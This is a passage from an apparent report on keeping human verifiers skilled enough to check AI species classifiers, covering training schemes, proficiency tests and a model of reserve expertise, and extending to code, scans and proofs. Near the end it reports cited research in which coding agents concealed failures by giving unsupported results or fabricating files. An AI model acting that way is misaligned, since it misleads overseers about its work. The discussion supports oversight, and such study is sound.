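Between courses, learners have to identify many ordinary specimens and have someone correct their mistakes. Common species show them how much one species can vary. A botanist who has handled hundreds of field scabious plants is less likely to mistake a plant with an odd leaf for a different species. Learners can then move on to lookalikes, juveniles and damaged specimens, and later check other people's identifications while an experienced verifier reviews their decisions.

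iRecord has part of what this last stage needs. Several recording schemes already share verification among a number of people, and verifiers at the 2019 workshop wanted an easier way to see what their colleagues had decided. The Biological Records Centre stressed that new verifiers must receive only records they can reliably judge. A newcomer might therefore begin with the ladybirds of one county.

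The museum's traineeship fitted much of this path into a year. Roach and West (2018), in *Identification Trainers for the Future*, divide it into four phases:

1. One month on collections, taxonomy and the handling of specimens.
2. Five months on the main groups, usually with three to five days on each alongside a curator or field ecologist.
3. Three months on a specialism, working on part of the museum's collection.
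4. Three months on teaching other people.

Roach spent the third phase choosing a reference set from old British dragonfly specimens, with one male and one female of each species where the collection allowed it. This meant comparing each species' abdomens, eye colours and colour forms. According to the British Lichen Society's *Identification Trainers for the Future*, three other trainees worked with lichen specialists in the museum's herbarium, so their mentors and the specimens were in the same building.

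Roach and West describe the year as a grounding, after which trainees would need work experience and further study to become specialists. How many years that takes varies with the group and with how often the learner can get a difficult specimen checked.

### Steps that disappear, and possible replacements

A classifier that decides the easy cases saves experienced verifiers time, but beginners practise on those cases. If software accepts a beginner's record of a common ladybird, no verifier looks at it, so the beginner gets no correction and no first contact with someone who knows beetles.

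The cases that remain are a poor substitute. Many are hard because the photograph is blurred or leaves out the important feature, so even the mentor may not be able to identify the species. A trainee who sees only these will learn when to give up, which is useful, but won't learn what the common species normally look like.

A set of cases that get steadily harder could replace some of the lost practice. It would start with clear specimens of common species, move on to lookalikes and juveniles, and finish with specimens labelled with plausible but wrong names. The trainee would write down a name and the features that support it before seeing the answer.

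Marine laboratories already have something similar. The North East Atlantic Marine Biological Analytical Quality Control scheme (NMBAQC) runs ring tests, in which it sends them sets of 25 invertebrates to identify. Afterwards, the organisers explain each mistake and send out a bulletin with photographs of each species and, where they have them, of the species that people confused it with. Laboratories keep their specimens for a few weeks so that they can look again, and they can dispute the official answer (Worsfold and Hall, 2025, *Benthic Invertebrate Component Annual Report*). When juveniles of two bivalves caused many errors, the organisers photographed each species at successive stages of growth.

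Another replacement is the unaided round, in which the trainee names a batch of specimens before seeing the software's suggestions. In the aircraft-identification test, people who answered first seldom switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. But the test measured how much people deferred to the AI, so it doesn't show whether unaided rounds also help them learn more.

The random audit of accepted cases suits these rounds because it consists mostly of ordinary specimens. In the diatom example, the expert would check 299 accepted specimens out of every 10,000 that arrived. A trainee could name the same 299 first. The expert would still have to name them independently, so the extra time would mainly be spent discussing the differences.

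AI tutoring is another possible method. Lowe and colleagues propose that iRecord give users AI feedback, which would also explain the software's suggestions, but this is untested. The experiments with Merlin and Flora Incognita are weak evidence about tutoring because those apps supply the name, while a tutor could withhold it and ask which feature the learner had used. The bumblebee website gave immediate feedback, but its results don't show what people retained.

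An AI tutor would also need reliable answers to teach from. One built on iNaturalist's model might teach its users to call every small dark ant *Monomorium minimum*. A fair trial would use specimens with vouchers. One group would learn from the tutor, while a second group would study the same cases with written feedback from a specialist. Both groups would then take a test on new specimens some months later.

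### What training programmes have produced

In 1995, the US National Science Foundation started one of the largest attempts to train specialists in neglected groups of organisms, the Partnerships for Enhancing Expertise in Taxonomy (PEET). The program also aimed to produce monographs and build computer resources for taxonomy. Rodman (2007), in *Reflections on PEET, the Partnerships for Enhancing Expertise in Taxonomy*, counts more than 60 projects in six rounds. Each received $750,000 over five years, or at least $45 million in all.

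Five years working on a monograph is long enough for a student to learn a group of species thoroughly. De Carvalho and colleagues pointed out that there are too few academic jobs afterwards, but that doesn't show what became of individual trainees. Some may still identify species from their group in a museum, in a government laboratory or in their spare time.

The British schemes are smaller, and they say more about what happened to people afterwards.

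| Scheme | People trained | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Identification Trainers for the Future, 2015–2018 | 15, each for a paid year | All found relevant work or entered higher education |
| Natural Talent, 2006–2016 | 44, each for a year | 90% got jobs in conservation soon afterwards |
| BioLinks, 2018–2022 | More than 5,500, mostly through courses and events | More than 35,000 additional invertebrate records |

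The Natural History Museum's *Identification Trainers for the Future* credits the scheme for its trainees' success. But the museum had more than 700 applicants for 15 places, so it could choose people who might have found work in the field anyway. West writes that many of the rejected applicants were excellent. Following them up would have provided a good comparison, though an imperfect one because the museum offered some of them free workshops.

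Working in conservation also doesn't mean someone can verify records. Roach went on to develop citizen-science training for schools and community groups, which is useful but doesn't require judging difficult records. West reports that some former trainees now run national recording schemes, but doesn't say how many trainees have done so. This result is more relevant because those schemes supply iRecord's verifiers.

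BioLinks reached far more people for much less money per head. The Field Studies Council, which ran it, puts the cost at £1.2 million, or about £220 per learner. The extra records reported in the West Somerset Free Press article *Nettlecombe plays its part in successful national project to train biological recorders* come to about six per learner. Some people went much further than the average. Watts (2023) had just changed career from an unrelated field. In one of the first weeks of the new job, Watts came across the BioLinks team running an earthworm survey with volunteers, and went on to take microscope courses and a course on insect collections.

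King and Smith's independent evaluation, *FSC BioLinks Strategic Evaluation Report* (2023), found that more people were recording invertebrates and sending in their records. It was harder to tell whether the data had changed how anyone managed land. Neither finding shows how many learners can now correct someone else's mistakes, and each new recorder adds to the verifiers' work.

European programmes have mostly reported what they built. The Distributed European School of Taxonomy (DEST) is now CETAF's online training platform. In *From Museums to Communities*, Lovric, Stathi and Casino (2026) describe how it prepares people to train others, but they don't say how many did so. To pass one DEST course, according to CETAF, students take an oral exam and present a curated collection with specimens from at least 50 insect families. This shows they can collect, prepare and sort insects, but verifying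 a species takes much more skill than recognising a family.

The EU's TETTRIs project, which held its closing event in April 2026, ran courses for future trainers on soil animals, freshwater animals and pollinators. It also built an online marketplace where people can search for taxonomists by the services they offer, which could help a project find a verifier quickly if one exists. CORDIS's *Strengthening Europe’s taxonomic capacity* lists these results along with ten policy briefs, but doesn't give the number of people trained or describe what they do now. CETAF planned to start a four-year successor, TETTRIX, in September 2026, according to its *From TETTRIs to TETTRIX*. The new project would be more informative if it tested its trainees at the end of each course and again two years later.

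### Testing people who identify species

Laboratories that monitor water quality have tested their staff for decades, and several schemes publish the results.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NMBAQC ring test 67, general marine invertebrates, 2024–25 | 24 sets of answers | 16% of species names differed from the organisers' |
| NMBAQC ring test 68, changes since a 1997 checklist, 2024–25 | 19 sets of answers | 20% of species names differed |
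| International phytoplankton test, 2024 | 86 analysts | 8 failed identification, 7 failed counting |
| Finnish bottom-living invertebrates, 2020 | Not stated | 81% of scores reached 90% of taxa correct |
| ICP Waters freshwater invertebrates, 2023 | 4 participants | 99.9% of species correct |

The last two rows come from SYKE's *Laboratorioiden välinen pätevyyskoe ZOO 10/2020* and NIVA's *Biological intercalibration* (2024). The large differences between the rows probably come more from the specimens than from the people identifying them. The NMBAQC organisers deliberately include species they have never sent before or that expose taxonomic problems. In test 67, four of the 25 species accounted for half the errors, and everyone correctly identified another six. One of the four, a small crustacean, is missing from the guide that most laboratories use. Most species in test 68 were missing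 from the standard literature, so even a careful analyst could mistake one for a related species.

The ring tests are for training and have no pass mark. NMBAQC does pass or fail laboratories on their routine work, by re-examining samples that they have already analysed. An auditor searches the leftover sediment for missed animals, checks the names and counts, and calculates the Bray–Curtis similarity between the two lists:

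Similarity = 100% × (1 − sum of the differences in counts ÷ sum of all counts in both lists)

A sample passes if its similarity is above 90%. In 2024–25, 87% of the 63 samples passed, although the auditors disagreed with at least one identification in 57% of them. Both figures are possible because the index depends on the number of animals. Suppose a sample contains 200 animals, and the laboratory gives all eight individuals of a rare species the name of a common relative. The count is then wrong by eight for each of the two species:

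Similarity = 100% × (1 − 16 ÷ 400) = 96%

The laboratory passes comfortably even though it misnames every individual of the rare species. That may be acceptable for measuring the general condition of the seabed, but a pass doesn't qualify anyone to verify rare species.

The phytoplankton test gives each analyst the same ten cultured species to identify and count in preserved seawater. In 2024, 75 of the 86 analysts (87%) passed both parts and four failed both. But the NMBAQC report on the test counts a name as correct if it is right at least to genus, which is easier than naming the species. In an accompanying online quiz, 49% of analysts scored above the 90% proficiency threshold, compared with 73.5% in 2022. This is weak evidence of a decline because the quizzes may have differed in difficulty.

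Zooplankton analysts have a ring test too. Ehmann reports that 16 people from 12 laboratories took the latest one and then met in Plymouth to go through the results and agree on the scoring. At such meetings, isolated specialists can find out if they have been using different names for the same animal.

British botanists can take the Field Identification Skills Certificate (FISC), which the Botanical Society of Britain and Ireland (BSBI) awards. Candidates name plant specimens in two laboratory tests, one with books and one without, and then list every species they can find at a site. BSBI's *Field Identification Skills Certificate (FISC)* explains that the assessors compare each list with one made by an expert who surveys the site on the same day. Candidates receive a level from 1 (beginner) to 5 (professional), or occasionally 6, rather than a pass or fail.

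The marking rewards caution. In the version that BSBI News (2023) describes, each of the two laboratory tests, the field survey and the number of false positives counts for a quarter of the score. Having few false positives turned out to be one of the best signs of a good recorder. A botanist who lists 80 species correctly and 15 wrongly may be less useful as a verifier than one who lists 65 with no mistakes.

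Candidates also estimated their own level beforehand, and those at level 3 and above did so very accurately. This suggests that experienced botanists know roughly which records they shouldn't judge. There is less reason to trust beginners' self-assessments. In Practice (2024) reports a survey in which just over a quarter of respondents rated their plant identification as basic, and warns that such ratings are no substitute for a test.

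Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, has run the test since 2015. *The FISC at Natural England* (Prendergast, 2020) reports that 34% of candidates were Natural England staff, 21% were consultants, 19% were private individuals such as recorders, and 1% were academics. The German state of Baden-Württemberg also holds formal examinations at several levels, together with universities, museums and accredited specialists. *Advancing Species Knowledge for Biodiversity Conservation* (Baumgärtner, 2026) describes them as part of an initiative that also created two professorships.

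Most of these tests ask people to name a specimen, whereas a verifier has to judge whether an existing name is correct. A recording scheme could adapt the tests by including some wrong names, as in an audit, to learn which groups each verifier can safely check.

### Paid posts, volunteers and the value of field skill

PEET is the best argument that courses fail without paid posts. If a student spends five years on one group of worms and then has to take a job in another field, much of that training may be wasted. But the posts needn't all be academic. Of the 36 laboratories that took part in NMBAQC's invertebrate scheme in 2024–25, 18 were private British consultancies and ten were British public bodies with monitoring duties. Those public bodies must have their samples audited. Regulation therefore creates paid identification work and requires checks on its quality, which a training grant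 cannot do.

Paid work doesn't guarantee that people keep learning. In 2018–19, only four laboratories sent specimens from their own reference collections to the NMBAQC scheme for a second opinion, although the scheme offers this as training. That year's *Benthic Invertebrate Component Report* also mentions a workshop that the organisers postponed because too few people had signed up. An employer who pays only for finished samples has little reason to give staff a week to study worms that are hard to identify.

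Volunteers can do the work where there are enough of them. McCulloch writes that the British Trust for Ornithology's BirdTrack received nearly six million bird records in 2021 by August. The national springtail scheme, which covers about as many species as Britain has breeding birds, had 15,000 records in total, going back to the 1800s. Volunteers who love birds won't switch to springtails just because a monitoring programme needs them there. The Field Studies Council's *FSC Biolinks Activity Plan* (2023) also notes that invertebrate recording is done largely by volunteers, who lack a complete route for developing their skills.

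The schemes that depend on volunteers also have to avoid wearing them out. Participants in the 2019 iRecord workshop proposed training events, standard replies for verifiers, and clearer requests for recorders to supply evidence with each record. They also wanted a published list of verifiers, but only with each person's consent, to avoid putting more pressure on them. These measures need few resources and would help verifiers who already have the skill, but they wouldn't produce new specialists in groups such as springtails.

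When a group has only a few experts, the best use of a salary may be to pay one of them to teach. The museum's traineeship drew on 33 of its experts, and 172 people who weren't trainees also attended its training. Afterwards, the museum created a permanent job managing its training in British wildlife. Volunteers need someone to learn from first, but they could then do much of the checking, as the new fungus and lichen verifiers on iRecord have done.

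Some ecologists expect AI to make this kind of expertise more valuable. Mammola (2026), in *Will AI inadvertently push a natural history renaissance?*, argues that AI is automating the coding and statistical modelling on which quantitative ecologists have built their careers. Automated analysis still depends on the quality of the data, so expert observation becomes the scarce resource. Naturalists and field ecologists may then see a resurgence if institutions act.

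The economic reasoning is plausible, but the condition matters a great deal. Universities closed taxonomy posts despite the long shortage of taxonomists. Cheaper analysis could free money for fieldwork, or institutions could spend less on ecology. If Mammola is right, we should see more job advertisements that require tested identification skills, and funders should start paying for expert checks as a separate item in project budgets.

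## How much expertise to hold in reserve

A funder willing to pay for expert checks still has to decide how many experts to keep. A project may hardly need them while its classifier works well. But if the classifier fails, perhaps because taxonomists have split a species or the project has moved to a new country, it is too late to start training people. In September 2026 Gan and Gan published a model of how much skill an organisation must already have to keep detecting errors after an automated check fails and before new training takes effect.

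In the model, people review work with help from an automated checker. The closest case in species identification is a verifier who judges volunteers' records and can see a classifier's output for each photograph. If the classifier becomes useless for some group of species, the verifier must rely on their own knowledge and any evidence that came with the record.

### Measuring skill without the tool

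Gan and Gan combine the share of wrong names that a verifier rejects (the hit rate) and the share of right names that they also reject (the false-alarm rate) into one number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from research on how well people tell a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.645 and 5% becomes −1.645. A verifier who rejects half of the wrong names and 5% of the right ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

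The formula must include the false-alarm rate because anyone can catch more errors by rejecting more records. A verifier who rejects 79% of the wrong names and 20% of the right ones also has a d′ of about 1.645. This person is stricter but no better at telling right names from wrong ones.

Gan and Gan measure capability as the square of d′, because the squares for independent sources of evidence can be added together. In one of their simulated organisations, people without special training have a d′² of 0.25, expertise adds 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. With the checker off, the total is 2.71, and people detect 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. With the checker on, the total is 8.96, and they detect 91.1% at the same false-alarm rate.

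The same arithmetic gives the skill needed to meet a detection target. To detect 90% of errors without the checker, at the same false-alarm rate, people would need a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Squaring this gives 8.56, and subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people have leaves 8.31, about 3.4 times the expertise this organisation holds.

### The reserve formula

Expertise shrinks if nobody renews it, because verifiers forget what they don't practise and some retire, move away or lose interest. New training makes up for this only after a delay, so Gan and Gan work out how much expertise is needed at the start for enough to remain when the first new training takes effect.

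Let K be the capability needed, q the share that survives each period, and L the number of periods before new training takes effect. After one period, a starting stock S has shrunk to S × q, and after two periods to S × q². The existing experts are on their own up to and including period L − 1, when the stock is at its lowest. It must still be at least K:

S × q^(L − 1) ≥ K, so S ≥ K ÷ q^(L − 1)

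In Gan and Gan's example, the target capability K is 1, 90% of capability survives each period, and training takes four periods. An organisation that starts with 1 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it misses the target from the second period onwards. To meet the target in all four periods, it needs to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372, which falls to 1.235, then 1.111, then 1.

Now take an insect family that needs four verifiers. Suppose that 10% of them are lost each year and that training a replacement takes six years:

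4 ÷ 0.9⁵ = 6.8

The family needs about seven verifiers at the start. The next table shows how the answer changes with the two assumptions.

| Verifiers lost per year | 3 years to train | 6 years to train | 10 years to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 12.2 | 29.8 |

Longer training increases the number of people needed, and the increase is larger when the loss rate is high. Going from three years of training to ten adds about two people at a 5% loss rate, but more than 23 at a 20% loss rate.

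Even seven may be too few, because the formula gives only the average number of people who remain. If each of seven people has an independent 10% chance of leaving each year, an average of 4.1 will be left after five years, but there is a 31% chance that fewer than four will be. Being at least 95% sure of still having four would require starting with eleven. A species group with only one or two experts in the country may be left with none.

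People already in training reduce the number required. If one trainee for the insect family will qualify in three years, it falls from 6.8 to 5.4. A second trainee qualifying in the same year reduces it only to 4.9, because the existing verifiers still have to cover the first two years without either trainee.

A steady supply of trainees can replace the extra experts. A group of four verifiers that loses 10% of its members a year needs 0.4 replacements a year, or one every two and a half years. If training takes six years, the group needs two or three people in training at all times. This is probably more realistic for most groups than finding seven specialists, but it works only if funders keep paying for trainees in years when nobody seems to need them.

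The number of verifiers is a simplified stand-in for Gan and Gan's measure, which describes how well people detect a particular kind of error. Suppose that each of the four verifiers has a d′ of 1.645. If they split the records, they detect 50% of errors, the same share as one person working alone, but they finish sooner. If all four examined every record, made independent mistakes and pooled their evidence perfectly, their combined d′ would be 3.29 and they would detect 95%. A scheme therefore has to decide whether it needs four people for the workload or for second opinions. It also has to test them, because four verifiers who no longer practise may have less combined skill than two who do.

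### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan's main result is that improving the checker can reduce the skill an organisation keeps, because an expert adds less when the checker already catches nearly everything. The table below applies their formula, at a 5% false-alarm rate, to a rise in human capability from 1 to 2.

| Checker | Errors detected with capability 1 | With capability 2 | Gain |
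|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |
| Least informative | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
| Most informative | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

In their simulation, a working checker has a 3% chance of being out of action in the next period. The extra unit of skill is worth 14.3 points if the checker is out of action. If the checker is still working, the unit is worth 9.4 points with the weakest checker and 0.2 with the strongest. On average, that makes it worth 9.5 points with the weakest checker and 0.6 with the strongest. Training costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the stronger checker buys less of it.

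The simulation has three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each knows that skill decays and chooses how much practice and training to provide to minimise its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. The checker works well for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability | Detection with checker working | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
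|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Going from the weakest checker to the strongest raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. People with no special training would detect 12.6%, so the organisation with the strongest checker has kept little expertise. In the model, organisations keep few experts because that costs least on average, not because they are careless or shifting the damage onto others.

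These outcomes are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the costs and decay rates for illustration. The 21.5% is also a worst case. Averaged over all failures, the organisation with the strongest checker detects about 28% of errors in the first period of a failure. But the simulated recovery is probably too fast for taxonomy, because training takes effect in the next period, while a new specialist in a difficult insect family might need years.

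The result also depends on what the checker does, since some tools make an expert more useful, for instance by finding the few photographs that need a closer look. In the model itself, the substitution always holds if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. At lower rates it can fail when people and the checker together detect fewer than half of the errors, because more evidence from one then makes evidence from the other more valuable.

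The model's assumption that human and automated evidence are independent is a more serious problem for species identification, because classifiers and verifiers often confuse the same species. Gan and Gan accept that adding up the evidence is inappropriate when the sources share errors. An organisation that does so could overestimate what its classifier contributes and cut more experts than even the cheapest plan would justify.

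### Lowest cost or a minimum standard

The organisation with the best checker has made a good choice if every missed error does the same damage and errors are equally common at all times. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only when the checker is unavailable, missing 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

A minimum standard requires people to detect, for example, at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails, however rarely that happens. This goal differs from minimising expected cost, which gives little weight to rare failures.

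Gan and Gan estimated what the 50% standard would cost if all three organisations started with the same capability of 2.5.

| Checker | Lowest cost per period | Extra cost of the standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 | 1.835 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 | 1.203 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.807 |

In this example, the standard adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them would keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises the total cost by 15%, but that total is still a third lower than with the intermediate checker. The increase is about a fifth of what an organisation saves by choosing the best checker over the intermediate one.

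The right goal depends on what the names are for. An atlas of common moths can tolerate a year of poor identifications if somebody corrects the records later. A plant-health service looking for one destructive beetle may not be able to correct a mistake in time, so it has a stronger case for a minimum standard.

A classifier can also fail just when errors in the records increase. Suppose a foreign species arrives that looks like a native one. The classifier doesn't have the new species on its list, and recorders start reporting it under the native name. A plan that assumed a constant error rate would keep too few experts to handle this. The minimum standard is unaffected because it concerns the share of errors detected and doesn't require estimating how often such a species will arrive.

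The value of reserve expertise also depends on how long failures last. Gan and Gan compared short and long failures of a checker that was out of action 20% of the time in both cases. When failures tended to persist, a first unit of expertise was worth 4.38 during a failure and 1.98 while the checker worked. When they didn't persist, it was worth 2.46 at any time. Retraining might fix iNaturalist's model for a well-photographed species within a month or two. A species with too few photographs to enter the model could stay missing for years, so long failures are likely in the groups that have few specialists.

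The results so far assume that an organisation bears all the harm from the errors it misses. If it bears only 30%, then with the intermediate checker it keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. Employers of taxonomists are often in this position. A museum pays the beetle specialist's salary, but the harm from a misidentified beetle may fall on a forester or a conservation agency. Even a museum that planned perfectly for its own budget would therefore keep too few specialists to meet everyone else's needs.

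### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

People who work in nuclear power and aviation already have to practise skills they seldom need. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires an operator at an American nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the job every quarter. That is 56 to 60 hours, or about 11% of a full-time quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the controls.

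Besides spending time on shift, operators must take a written examination and an annual operating test. As part of their retraining, they must also practise for events they may never meet at work. They practise for some every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and for others every two years, such as the failure of an automatic control system. Practice on a simulator counts if the simulator closely resembles the plant. The details may change, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules in September 2026. The revision would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

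The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires American airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in an approved simulator. A pilot who doesn't meet this requirement must make three more takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, including at least one takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

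The pilots' rule counts takeoffs and landings, which are a poor measure of how much of a flight the pilot controls by hand. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often they did. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation was on for 90% of flight time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

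The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to fly manually only in "low-threat" environments, although its managers said the airline rarely, if ever, flew in them.

Tests didn't fill the gap, because pilots could use some automation during them. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said most people switched on the autopilot as soon as they could. The auditors also cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The group's average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA's standard of 4. The audit doesn't describe current training, because a newer rule has required airlines since 2019 to train and test pilots in manually flown arrivals and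 departures.

A recording scheme could easily make the same mistake if it counted the records each verifier approved. Someone who accepts 500 hoverflies in a batch with the software's names beside them gets much less practice than someone who names 50 unaided. The scheme should count unaided identifications and test people with the software's suggestions turned off.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations checking automated classifiers adopt three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, rather than on hours. Just as reactor operators practise for a loss of coolant, a verifier might practise on a planted record of a rare pest labelled as its common lookalike.

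Reactor operators do this in paid time, while most British verifiers are volunteers who can leave if the demands become tiresome. If such a rule raised the yearly loss of verifiers for the insect family from 10% to 15%, the scheme would need nine instead of seven. Occasional voluntary tests with useful feedback are probably a safer way to start.

### Loss rates that nobody has measured

The 10% loss in the insect example is invented, and no study has measured how fast practised identifiers lose their skill. The colonoscopy and pilot studies don't give a yearly rate of skill loss for people who identify beetles or lichens. A scheme could at least estimate turnover from its own membership lists, though this would miss people who stay on the list while their skill fades.

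Gan and Gan propose repeating comparable tests and relating each score to the previous one and to the practice and training in between. This would take a lot of testing. With 100 wrongly named and 100 correctly named specimens, the d′² of their intermediate organisation has a standard error of about 0.8. In the simulation, that organisation would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice or training, so one pair of tests couldn't detect the loss. A test of this size could still show that the organisation is far below the level needed for a 90% target.

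Schemes with many bird or plant verifiers could pool their results. In the insect family, four people would each have to examine 200 specimens, which would take 300 hours per person at the midge specialist's pace of about an hour and a half per specimen. For small groups, the reserve formula is therefore most useful for comparing plans. They can use it to see whether shortening the training or persuading people to stay would help more, even if nobody knows the exact loss rate.

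### Other ways to cover a gap

A project may need fewer experts if it has another source of evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. A well-checked DNA barcode library could provide this evidence for many butterflies. If the remaining evidence is good enough to meet the target, the formula's K is zero and the project needs no reserve for that task.

Waiting for a specialist is often cheaper than keeping one in reserve, because a voucher specimen can be stored until one is available. Waiting doesn't help an inspector who has to decide today whether to release a shipment of plants, although it might be possible to hold the shipment until an expert elsewhere replies.

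An organisation can also accept more false alarms while its checker is unavailable. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection in the organisation with the least expertise from 21.5% to 50.6%. It also roughly halves the capability needed to meet a 90% target, from 8.31 to 4.26.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records in a recording scheme have wrong names. The stricter policy would catch about 25 of them instead of 11, but would also reject 190 correct records instead of 48. If recorders can answer the extra queries with a better photograph or a specimen, the stricter policy may be worthwhile for a few months. But if every query goes back to the same few verifiers, they will spend much of their time on records that were already correct.

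## What carries over to checking other AI outputs

The arithmetic of samples and reserves works for brain scans or computer code as well as it does for beetles. The experience of species identification is a less certain guide, because it comes from a field with five features that others may lack:

1. An answer that doesn't depend on the classifier exists, but it is expensive. Someone has to examine the specimen, sequence its DNA or listen to the recording.
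2. Errors surface late. One cuckoo wasp kept the wrong name from 1959 until specialists recently looked at it again.
3. The categories change, as when zoologists described a new porcupine in 2025.
4. Part of the skill is tacit, meaning that experts find it easier to use than to write down as rules.
5. The volume is far beyond what people can check. One reviewer would need about 150 years for BirdNET's labels from a single park in a single year.

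A reserve of experts matters less when errors become obvious quickly, because users find most of them. Even a well-designed sample of outputs can't be used to measure accuracy if nobody can get independent answers to compare them with.

### Brain scans, code and research papers

Medical image reading has most of these features in a milder form. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the example of software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The software highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the software's performance.

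In medicine, independent evidence of the right diagnosis often appears without anyone looking for it. If the software and the doctor both miss a bleed, the patient may get worse within hours and have another scan. But a missed slow-growing tumour can go unnoticed for years, and by then the patient may be at a different hospital. The categories are more stable than in taxonomy, since what counts as a bleed doesn't change.

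The biggest difference is that hospitals already employ experts to read scans when the software arrives. Random audits and planted errors should therefore carry over well, but we can infer little about radiology from the shortage of beetle specialists. Loss of skill is the more relevant worry for hospitals, though the evidence for it is still limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that the colonoscopy study covered only nineteen doctors, whose detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

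A flaw in code may stay hidden for years if it lies outside the cases that somebody thought to test, even though anyone can run the code and a crash is obvious within seconds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study of experienced developers overseeing coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of separate parts.

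Unit tests, like the checklist of local birds in the Gothenburg study, reject some impossible answers but let plausible wrong ones through. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. iNaturalist has this problem when its users put the same wrong name into both the training and test sets.

A code reviewer has an advantage over a botanist working from a photograph, because the project keeps every line of code and a later expert can re-examine all of it. But a developer's expertise can be as narrow as a beetle specialist's. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who relies too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language unfamiliar to the developer.

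Research results are probably the AI output most like species identification. Checking an experiment independently means repeating it, and few people have the time or equipment. The number of papers to check is also rising fast. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, reports about 800 submissions in each of the past two years and says AI has made it much easier to produce papers that their own authors don't understand. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 60,000 in two years.

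STOC responded by limiting each author to five papers and publishing every submission under its authors' names. The organisers hope this will discourage unfinished drafts. Publication also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. A recording scheme is less able to limit submissions, because it can ask volunteers for better photographs but could not reasonably cap the number of records they send.

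Agents may also be harder to check than any species classifier. BirdNET makes the same mistakes whoever reviews them, but developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired reviewers will approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and that training will then produce more of them, though they have not measured this. They also cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary would miss this, so they recommend comparing summaries with the raw log of the agent's actions, which serves the same purpose as a voucher specimen.

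### What a proof checker does

In mathematics, an independent check can be cheap. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed within a day:

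1. The statement is the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the version in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. The files prove exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared Mathlib's version with Alpöge's.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

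Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of those programs checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. That would be a serious weakness in a species audit, but it hardly mattered here because the checking programs determined whether each step was valid, and anyone could run them again.

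The certification relied on human judgement mainly to vet the statement being proved. Nobody had to read 17 million lines to know that the proof was correct, but if the experts had vetted the statement badly, the computers could have confirmed a correct proof of something else.

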